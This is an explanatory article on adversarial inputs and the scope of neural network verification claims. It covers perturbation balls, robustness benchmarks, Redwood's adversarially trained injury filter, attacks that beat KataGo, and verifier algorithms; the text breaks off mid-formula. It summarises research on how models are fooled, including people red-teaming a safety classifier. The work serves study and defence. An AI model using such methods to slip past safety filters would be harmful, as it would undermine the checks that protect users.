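# Adversarial Inputs and the Scope of Verification: Which Inputs a Safety Claim Should Cover

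## What a verification claim says

Verification, in computer science, means showing that a system behaves as required in every case within a stated range, not just in the cases somebody has tried. Engineers have verified circuits and programs for decades, but neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are a newer and harder target. A neural network turns one list of numbers (such as the pixel values of a photograph) into another (such as a score for each label the photograph might deserve). Training on examples sets the numbers inside the network that govern this conversion, so no programmer wrote down why a given input should lead to a given output. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) defines verification of such a network as checking that its output has some desirable property for all inputs within a certain set.

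A verification claim guarantees a system's behavior only for a specified set of inputs. Researchers who agree on the mathematics still disagree about what the set should include, and most of all about whether it should include inputs crafted to make the system fail. A claim that covers crafted inputs is stronger, but it is harder to prove and more often false.

### The three parts of a claim

A verification claim names a system f, an input set X and a property P, and it has the form

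for every x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes the verification claim as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where Y is the set of acceptable outputs. This and the form using P(f(x)) are equivalent, since P(f(x)) means that f(x) lies in Y.

Take a classifier that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car, the example that Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) use in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. It receives a picture from the camera, computes a score for each type of sign and reports the type with the highest score; if that type is "stop", the car brakes. Let x₀ be one photograph of a stop sign. An engineer might claim that the answer stays "stop" under any slight change to the picture. To make "slight" exact, she fixes a number ε and lets X contain every picture in which no pixel value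 differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε:

X = { x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }.

This set is a perturbation ball around x₀, where ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. The property P is that the score for "stop" exceeds the score for every other sign. Researchers call it local robustness when the output class stays the same throughout such a ball.

A network can give the same answer throughout a region and still be wrong. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) count a network as safe at x₀ if it assigns every point in a region around x₀ the same class as x₀. A classifier that labeled this stop sign and every point in the region around it as a yield sign would pass. Liu and colleagues include the desired label in P, which rules out this error for any photograph whose true label is known.

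X can be a set other than a ball, and P can be about something other than labels. For a controller of a physical machine, P can be a limit that the output must never cross. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* gives the example of a network with a single output that should rise whenever any input rises.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, split the problem differently, into a system, the environment it operates in and a specification of correct behaviour. When they analyse attacks on a network, they treat the attacker as the environment. In these terms, X describes the world the system will work in, and that description can be wrong. They consider finding a suitable formalisation one of the biggest challenges in verifying AI systems.

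Image classifiers make P hard to write down as well. Huang and colleagues point out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the classifier should agree with a human and nobody can write a formula for what a human would see. The ball avoids this problem if ε is small enough that every picture in it still looks like a stop sign to a person, since the known label of x₀ then applies to all of them. Huang and colleagues assume that the label holds throughout the ball, but concede that the region where this is true is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely.

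### One failure refutes, and many successes do not prove

A counterexample is an input x* in X for which the property fails. If the classifier labels even one picture in the ball around x₀ as "yield", the claim is false, because it covers every picture in the ball. An engineer may be able to tolerate one misclassified picture, but she then needs a different claim, such as one about how rarely the classifier fails.

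The two possible verdicts therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to back up. The rules of the annual contest for neural network verifiers show this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the burden of proof is on the tool reporting the violation. It must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on that input and check the output. A tool earns ten points for a correct answer of either kind and loses 150 for a wrong one.

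A counterexample also has to lie inside X, and the contest had trouble with exactly that. Computers round numbers, so earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues observe that loosening the input constraints changes the problem: a property that is true on the original set can be false on the slightly larger one, and then two tools with opposite answers could both be correct. From 2026 the submitted input must satisfy the original constraints with no tolerance at all. (The organisers still forgive tiny rounding differences in the output, up to 10⁻⁴, but a counterexample that needs this allowance cannot count against a tool that reported a proof.)

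Trying every input would establish that a claim is true, but there can be far too many inputs to try. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of the multiplication circuit in a computer at his university. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit integers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Pictures allow far more possibilities. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Even if each value may only stay the same or change by one, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures to check.

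So engineers test a sample. Dijkstra famously said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds a qualification that he himself accepted: if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct, and even if it has infinitely many, tests settle whether it is correct on the inputs tested. In the notation above, a passed test of n pictures proves the claim whose X is those n pictures, but it doesn't prove the claim for any other picture in the ball.

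In their 2017 essay *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot make the same point in terms of bounds. If testing finds n inputs that cause failure, then at least n such inputs exist. A security guarantee requires knowing that at most n exist, and testing can't establish that. A test that finds no failures gives a lower bound of zero, which was already known before the test. This matters in practice because an attacker may search differently from the tester. Their example is a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, which computes its change to the picture in a single step, but fails against a slower attack that searches for the change by numerical optimisation.

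Dijkstra's solution was to reason about all inputs at once from the mechanism's internal structure, rather than treat the mechanism as a black box. Verifiers for neural networks do the same.

### Adversarial and realistic inputs

An adversarial input is one that a person or search process has chosen in order to make the system fail. The older term is "adversarial example", which Ian Goodfellow coined while helping to write a 2013 paper, where it implied a change to an image too small for the eye to notice. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) concedes that the field has no standard definition and argues for one based on the attacker's intention. Under this definition, the change need not be small. The model's output is judged against the correct answer rather than human perception, which only approximates it because people fall for optical illusions. An input counts as adversarial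 even if it fails to fool the model, because if only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial inputs would always be 100%.

A realistic input is one the system would meet in ordinary use, without anyone trying to make it fail. The set of realistic inputs is larger than the test set, the examples developers hold back from training to measure accuracy, and nobody has a complete list of it. Developers usually assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source, but the people who assemble these collections tend to pick clean, well-framed pictures, unlike the ones users take. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that a car's classifier may work badly merely because the car's camera differs from the one that took the training images.

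One of these two definitions classifies an input by how it came about and the other by what kind of input it is, and a single picture can meet both. Goodfellow's example is a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A vision model that was up to date at the time gave it only one tag, "material". He counts the photograph as adversarial because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same photograph to show somebody the apple, it would have been an ordinary input. Huang and colleagues likewise include among harmful changes to camera images some that often happen without malice, such as resizing, cropping and changes in lighting. A classifier may receive an image of a stop sign in low evening sun by chance, or because an attacker searched through lighting conditions until one fooled it.

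A claim of the form "for every x in X" includes or excludes a picture based on its pixels, which don't show who made the picture or why. To exclude adversarial inputs from X, an engineer therefore has to describe what the remaining inputs look like, rather than what anyone intended. Any adversarial input that fits that description stays in X.

Goodfellow stresses that attackers also differ from ordinary users in being able to repeat a mistake at will. An attacker who has found one picture that causes a mistake can send it every time, even if the mistake would occur only once in a million ordinary drives.

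### Two separate choices

Goodfellow and Papernot treat the choice between testing and verification as independent of the choice of inputs. They define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving convincing reasons to believe that it will behave properly across a very wide range of situations. With either method, an engineer must also decide whether to cover only "naturally occurring" inputs or arbitrary ones.

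Testing and verification can each be done on naturally occurring or unusual inputs. Measuring accuracy on a test set is testing on naturally occurring inputs, and most of machine learning has relied on it. Measuring accuracy after altering the test pictures with an attack is testing on unusual inputs. For verification on naturally occurring inputs, Goodfellow and Papernot point to statistical learning theory, which gives probable upper limits on the error rate for new examples, provided they come from the same source as the training data. These limits are often so conservative that engineers do not use them. Verification on unusual inputs is a proof for a whole set of inputs, such as the ball around x₀, regardless of how the inputs arise.

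A respectable claim of correctness can restrict X, leaving some inputs out. Goodfellow and Papernot compare this choice with compilers, which translate a programmer's text into instructions for a machine. For some texts a compiler's behaviour is undefined, meaning that any output is permitted, yet engineers still rely on compilers. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to classifiers, though. The definition of a programming language sets out in writing which programs fall outside it, and programmers can learn to avoid them. No comparable document exists for pictures of traffic signs, and someone who spray-paints a sign need not keep to the inputs the claim covers.

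They conclude that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional uses of machine learning, but that security guarantees require verification that covers unusual inputs. In 2017 they wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." That statement is now dated, since eleven teams submitted verifiers to the 2026 contest, although Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

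Goodfellow and Papernot also acknowledged that a proof about a ball falls well short of the guarantee they wanted. The ball surrounds one known photograph, but the car will meet stop signs that no one has photographed yet. They wrote that "we cannot imagine all future naturally occurring inputs". The ball's shape is also somewhat arbitrary, since the true region of pictures that show a stop sign is presumably larger and much less regular. With McDaniel, they later added that an attacker may find a way to change some pixels by far more than ε without changing the picture's meaning, and a proof about the ball doesn't cover the altered picture.

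### The dispute in its simplest form

Many engineers would say that the claim about the traffic-sign classifier should not cover images that no camera will ever produce. A failure that never occurs in use harms nobody, and working on it leaves less time for rain, glare and dirty signs. The opposing view is that nobody can guarantee which inputs will occur, so a claim that depends on such a guarantee is no more reliable than that guarantee.

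The question of which inputs a correctness claim should cover is older than neural networks. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra argued that a multiplier must be correct for any pair of numbers, even though it performs a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications over its whole lifetime. From what he called a "simple-minded" point of view, only those few need to come out right, but nobody knows beforehand which few they will be. A programmer writes "the product of a and b" without knowing the values of a and b, and she may do so only if the circuit would multiply any pair correctly.

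The reply applies only partly to pictures. Every pair of integers has a correct product, so it is easy to say what the multiplier should do with all of them. But most arrangements of pixels are noise, and it is unclear what it would mean for the classifier to label them correctly. Defenders of a narrower claim can fairly say that Dijkstra never had to deal with such inputs. His argument still applies to the many unexpected pictures that do show a stop sign.

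In 2018, Goodfellow calculated how often attacks would have to occur for an image classifier hardened against them to make fewer mistakes overall than an undefended one. The hardened model was less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it came out ahead only if attacks occurred more than about 7.1% of the time. He warned that a smarter attack could lower either model's accuracy and so change this figure. He also doubted the calculation's assumption that the share of attacks is the same whichever model the engineer picks. Attackers may more often target the model that is easier to fool, in which case the inputs a model receives depend partly on which inputs it gets wrong.

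## Why covering adversarial inputs makes a claim stricter

Take two candidate input sets for the traffic-sign classifier. Set A holds the pictures that a car's camera would take in ordinary driving. Set B holds all of those, plus every picture that someone could make from one of them by changing its pixel values slightly. If the classifier is right on every picture in B, it is right on every picture in A, since each picture in A is also in B. The reverse does not follow, because a proof about A leaves open what happens on the altered pictures. In symbols, when A ⊆ B,

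(P(f(x)) holds for every x in B) ⇒ (P(f(x)) holds for every x in A).

A misclassified picture in A refutes both claims, while one in B but outside A refutes only the claim about B. Adding inputs to the set can therefore make a true claim false, but not the reverse.

An engineer can therefore admit that an attacker's picture fools the classifier and still be right about A. A critic has to show either that the picture belongs in A or that the claim should cover a different set of inputs.

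The argument holds only when one set contains the other, and a perturbation ball around one photograph does not contain the other photographs that the camera will take. It also applies only to a single fixed network. Retraining the network to do better on B produces a different network, which may do worse on A.

### Random changes and chosen changes

How much stricter the larger claim is depends on the system, and a linear score shows how large the difference can get. Let the score be

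s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

with n = 10,000 inputs and every weight equal to +1 or −1. Suppose that the present input scores 10 and that the system behaves safely as long as the score stays above 0, which leaves a safety margin of 10. Now change every input by 0.01, some up and some down.

If coin flips decide the directions, the shift in the score is a sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01. Its average is zero and its variance is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so its standard deviation is 1. Most of the terms cancel, and the sum would have to land ten standard deviations below its average to use up the margin. By Hoeffding's bound, if independent terms each lie in an interval of width cᵢ, the chance that their sum falls at least t below its average is at most exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²). Here each width is 0.02, so Σcᵢ² = 4, and with t = 10 the bound is exp(−50), which is less than 2 in 10²². A tester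 who tried a billion random changes every second would wait, on average, more than 160,000 years for the first failure.

An attacker who knows the weights subtracts 0.01 from each input whose weight is +1 and adds 0.01 to each input whose weight is −1. Every change lowers the score, and the total shift is 100, ten times the margin. Changes of just over 0.001 per input would have been enough to exceed the margin.

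When each of n inputs changes by ε, random changes typically shift the score by about ε√n, while changes chosen by an attacker shift it by εn, which is √n times as much. That ratio is less than 2 for three inputs, about 55 for the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, and 100 for 10,000 inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights well. With 10,000 inputs and changes of size 0.01, the score crosses the line once more than 5,500 of the changes point the wrong way. If the directions are random, about 5,000 do, give or take 50. An attacker who guesses each weight's sign correctly just 56% of the time would succeed in about 98% of attempts.

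Ordinary disturbances fit neither case. Darkening a picture lowers all its values together, so the changes are not independent. If 6,000 of the weights were +1 and 4,000 were −1, lowering every input by 0.01 would shift the score by −20 and move it across the decision boundary without any attacker. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can handle fog or dusk.

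The example leaves out most of what makes neural networks difficult. In a linear score, each input has the same effect everywhere, so the best attack is the same for every starting point, and the worst-case change in the score is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker has to search afresh for each picture, and a change that lowers the score at first may stop lowering it as the change grows. Small changes may also have no effect on a network's output. The example proves that a system can be almost perfectly safe under random changes and certain to fail under chosen ones, but whether a given network behaves this way has to be tested by experiment.

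### From errors in noise to adversarial errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that image classifiers resemble the linear case closely enough that nobody should find adversarial errors surprising. They added random noise to a picture by drawing a separate change for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and recorded the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong. For a linear classifier this share fixes the distance d from the original picture to the nearest error:

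d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the probability below it. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a 3,072-value picture is further away, at σ√n ≈ 5.54. If 1% of these copies cause errors, there is therefore also an error about 24 times closer to the original picture, in the right direction.

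They then tested real networks on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the picture in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping it within a set distance of the original. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the formula's prediction, though individual pictures can differ. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest picture the network would label a miniature poodle was at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

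Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no assumption about the network or the shape of its error set. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With the numbers above, that distance is about 0.23.

That result applies to pictures that are already noisy, not to the clean original. Imagine a classifier that is wrong exactly on the pictures more than about 5.7 away from the original. It errs on about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, and most noisy copies are close to an error, as the theorem implies, but the original is not. The team found by experiment that errors lie close to clean pictures in the networks they tested, and this might not be true of a different kind of network.

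This result explains why adversarial errors exist and lets an engineer predict roughly where they are from random tests, but random tests still can't establish the stricter claim. By the same formula, a classifier tested with heavy noise (σ = 0.6) would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ before its nearest error lay further than 5 from the clean picture. Nobody can confirm such a rate by plain sampling, and networks had far higher error rates. A network the team trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with moderate noise (σ = 0.15) classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

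Making a model more robust to adversarial inputs does not reliably make it more robust to naturally corrupted ones. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. It raised a CIFAR-10 model's average accuracy on a benchmark of common corruptions, such as blur and fog, from 76.3% to 80.9%. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with the most severe loss of contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% on those with the thickest fog. Cars encounter fog far more often than attacks. The subset argument does not apply to foggy images, because they lie outside the small balls around the training images that adversarial training covered.

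An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits was a different exception. It resisted small changes but got only 78.2% right under random noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. It seems to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes and means the classifier no longer resembles a linear score.

The connection can help test defences. Several published defences appeared to work only because they stopped standard attacks from finding errors that were still there. Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not improve performance under random noise either, so a quick noise test would have given reason to doubt them.

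### Clean and worst-case accuracy

Researchers usually express the difference between the two claims with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that a model labels correctly. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture only if the model labels it correctly and an attack finds no wrongly labelled picture in the ball around it. A model's worst-case accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, because the ball includes the original picture.

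The public leaderboard RobustBench measures worst-case accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the results of all 186 defended models listed there, which date from 2018 to 2024. The limits below use pixel values from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight of the usual 255 brightness steps.

| Pictures and limit on the change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean worst-case accuracy |
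|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Developers had trained all these models specifically to resist such changes, yet on three of the four tasks the average model still lost more than 25 percentage points of accuracy. The best models do better, and the leader on CIFAR-10 labels 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% in the worst case.

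Even these worst-case figures are upper limits, because an attack can miss an error. The CIFAR-10 runner-up would have ranked first with its score of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack fitted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, invites outside researchers to try such tailored attacks, so that developers do not merely learn to beat AutoAttack.

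Bunzel is mainly interested in how much accuracy a network loses when it is defended. Papers on defences seldom report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. Where a figure existed for an undefended network of the same architecture, the defended networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures (for the 8/255 limit), 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The undefended figures come from other people's training runs, so part of the difference may reflect how carefully each team trained. The loss comes from retraining, not from the logic of sets, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could avoid it.

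A good worst-case score inside small balls is also weak evidence about how a classifier handles crafted pictures outside them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four robust ImageNet classifiers, with clean accuracies of 71% to 80% and worst-case accuracies of 42% to 62%. They searched outside the balls, among the outputs of a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into a realistic example such as an image. They looked for pictures to which two classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

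Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50% because the search selected pictures on which two of them disagree. Whichever label a person picks, one of the two matches it and the other doesn't. The result for 17 other robust models is more informative because they had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. Reznik and colleagues concede that the pictures do not always look natural, so a failure on one of them may refute only a claim that covers a very large set of inputs.

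### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, removed the limit on how far an adversarial input could differ from an original example and let people write any text they liked. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), a language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth, and a classifier rejects the proposal if it introduces a new injury. The model keeps proposing sentences until one passes. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through, and it stands in for a catastrophic action by a future AI system.

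The filter was reliable on ordinary stories from the start. The team estimated that, with a strict threshold, about 0.003% of the sentences that passed contained an injury, so someone checking random outputs would have to read about 30,000 to find one. But contractors trying to fool the filter, using a tool that suggested which words to replace, needed 13 minutes per failure.

The team then trained the classifier on several thousand of the failures people had found. Finding a new failure then took twice as long with the tool (26 minutes) and three times as long without it. The estimated failure rate on ordinary stories went from 0.003% to 0.002%, too small a change to count as an improvement. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a much lower failure rate, and he expected that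 the classifier would have been less robust to attacks unlike those used in training.

The ratio of 30,000 readings to 13 minutes doesn't measure the size of the gap, because the two figures describe different sets of texts. The contractors wrote both the story and its continuation, including continuations that the language model would hardly ever have proposed. If the classifier misses such a text, that refutes the claim that it catches every injury anyone could write, but not the narrower claim that the whole system, with this language model in it, is safe on ordinary stories. The time also depends on who is searching and with what tool, so a longer search makes the stricter claim harder to refute but no more true.

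### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. An attacker can only play legal moves, so the program should be ready for every position she can bring about. The positions of ordinary games are a subset of these. Because a program may lose to a stronger player without being defective, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for an opponent that beats a superhuman program but loses to human amateurs.

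The team attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and before each move it explores possible continuations, which researchers count in "visits". The team trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game, so the team added a rule to prevent this. When they repeated the attack, the new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured.

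This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

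These games are evidence against the idea that great skill brings robustness by itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the research group behind much of the Go work, reached that conclusion but also gave the best reason to doubt it. KataGo is bad at positions that require careful counting, so it may have lost because it still lacks a skill that better programs will have. The essay adds that more capable systems are often harder to fool, though capability has not guaranteed robustness.

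Training on known counterexamples protected KataGo against the original attack but not against a variant of it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

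A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on trap positions, which had continued for another year. A new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 network at 512 visits, using a different kind of trap in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

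For the second defence, the team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final program nearly always beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. An adversary from outside these rounds, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, trained with more compute, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

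The third defence replaced KataGo's architecture, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a long ring. The team trained a program with a vision transformer, which has no built-in bias towards small neighbourhoods, to the level of top human players. The program lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack.

The various rings look much alike to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against them. The programs learned to handle the rings they had encountered but still failed on new ones, so the developers could support something close to a claim about known attacks, rather than one about all legal play. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program. In their nine rounds, the obstacle was the amount of computing needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times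 the amount needed to train KataGo to withstand them.

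## How a verifier proves a property for every input in a set

The ball around the photograph of the stop sign contains too many pictures to test one by one, and infinitely many if pixel values can be any real number. A verifier therefore analyzes the whole set at once. For each neuron, the basic unit of calculation in a network, it computes a range that contains the neuron's value for every input in the set. If every value in the output's range satisfies the property, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, the verifier splits the set into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each one.

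### A network with two inputs

In most of the networks that verifiers handle, a neuron forms a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network has two such neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 3 everywhere on X, the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

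Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This proves that y never exceeds 4 at any of the infinitely many points in the square, but it neither proves the claim about 3 nor produces a counterexample.

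The limit of 4 is too high because the intervals don't capture how the two neurons depend on each other. Neuron h₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where h₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the problem with the same two sums and no ReLU. Adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂ gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4.

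We can cut the square at x₂ = 0. In the upper half, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1. This gives h₁ ≤ 2, h₂ ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3. In the lower half, the bounds on h₁ and h₂ swap, and y is again at most 3. The halves cover the square, so the claim is true.

More cuts give a tighter limit on y. On a strip where x₂ runs from a to a + w, h₁ is at most 1 + a + w and h₂ is at most 1 − a, so y is at most 2 + w. Four strips of width 0.5 prove that y ≤ 2.5, and 200 strips prove that y ≤ 2.01. The true maximum is 2, but intervals alone cannot prove y ≤ 2 with any finite number of strips.

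No amount of cutting can prove that y is at most 1.5 on this square, because y = 2 at the point (1, 0). The same claim about the same network is true if both inputs must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Intervals over this smaller square give y ≤ 2, and cutting it at x₂ = 0 lowers the limit to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

### Tighter bounds and other ways to split

A method called CROWN keeps the connection between neurons by carrying formulas in the original inputs instead of bare numbers. ReLU bends at zero, so CROWN replaces it with straight lines that lie above and below it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

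ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. CROWN thus proves the engineer's claim without any cut.

Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), so it can serve as a lower bound. Setting λ = 0 for both neurons gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Setting λ = 1 for both gives y ≥ 2x₁, which only guarantees y ≥ −2. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by numerical optimisation. Since every permitted slope gives a valid bound, a poor search can make the bound looser but never wrong.

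The extra work matters more in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread CROWN's calculation over two graphics processors, which forced them to use plain intervals for some inner layers. This changed the output limits by less than a millionth for a digit classifier labelled 256×2 in the contest's files, but by up to 5.6 for the deeper 256×4 version and up to 792 for 256×6. All the limits remained valid, but limits that wide would rarely prove anything useful.

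A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of an input, treating the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. Within each case the ReLU is a straight line. If both neurons in the example are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is positive, y = x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is positive, y = x₁ − x₂. Both expressions are at most 2. If neither neuron is positive, y = 0. These four cases prove y ≤ 2, which a verifier using intervals could not prove with any finite number of strips.

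In the general procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes limits for each piece of the input set, drops the pieces where those limits prove the property, and splits the rest again. With n ReLU neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for a network of 300 neurons. In practice, the verifier doesn't have to check most of them separately, because many neurons keep the same sign throughout the input set and a good limit settles many cases at once. But the problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, so no known method is fast on every network. One benchmark in the 2026 verification contest translates logic puzzles into networks, so a verifier has to solve the puzzle to settle the claim.

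SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in that contest, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, while five tools that used splitting proved 139 each.

### Sound and complete verifiers

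A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds are sound, but the claim y ≤ 2 shows that they are incomplete even with cuts along the inputs. Splitting on neurons can be both sound and complete, because once the sign of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear formula on that piece and linear programming can find its exact maximum.

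Completeness is of little use without soundness. As Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. But the program is unsound because, like testing, it can miss a counterexample that exists. The contest includes a tool of roughly this kind, SobolBox, whose developers state that its reports of "true" are high-confidence but unsound.

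A verifier that is sound but not complete is safer, though an engineer may wait a long time for a useful answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches true or false "given enough time". Users set a time limit, so even a complete verifier often ends with "unknown", which is not evidence that the property is false.

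### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about every input in a ball without looking inside the network. The engineer builds a new classifier from the old one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each copy, using the same kind of noise as Ford and colleagues, with standard deviation σ. It then runs the old classifier on them and reports the most common answer.

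Let p be the chance that the old classifier answers "stop" on a noisy copy of the photograph x₀. Suppose an attacker alters the photograph by a total distance r, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r, and p may fall. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics, it falls furthest if the pictures labelled "stop" fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In that worst case the chance of "stop" becomes

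Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

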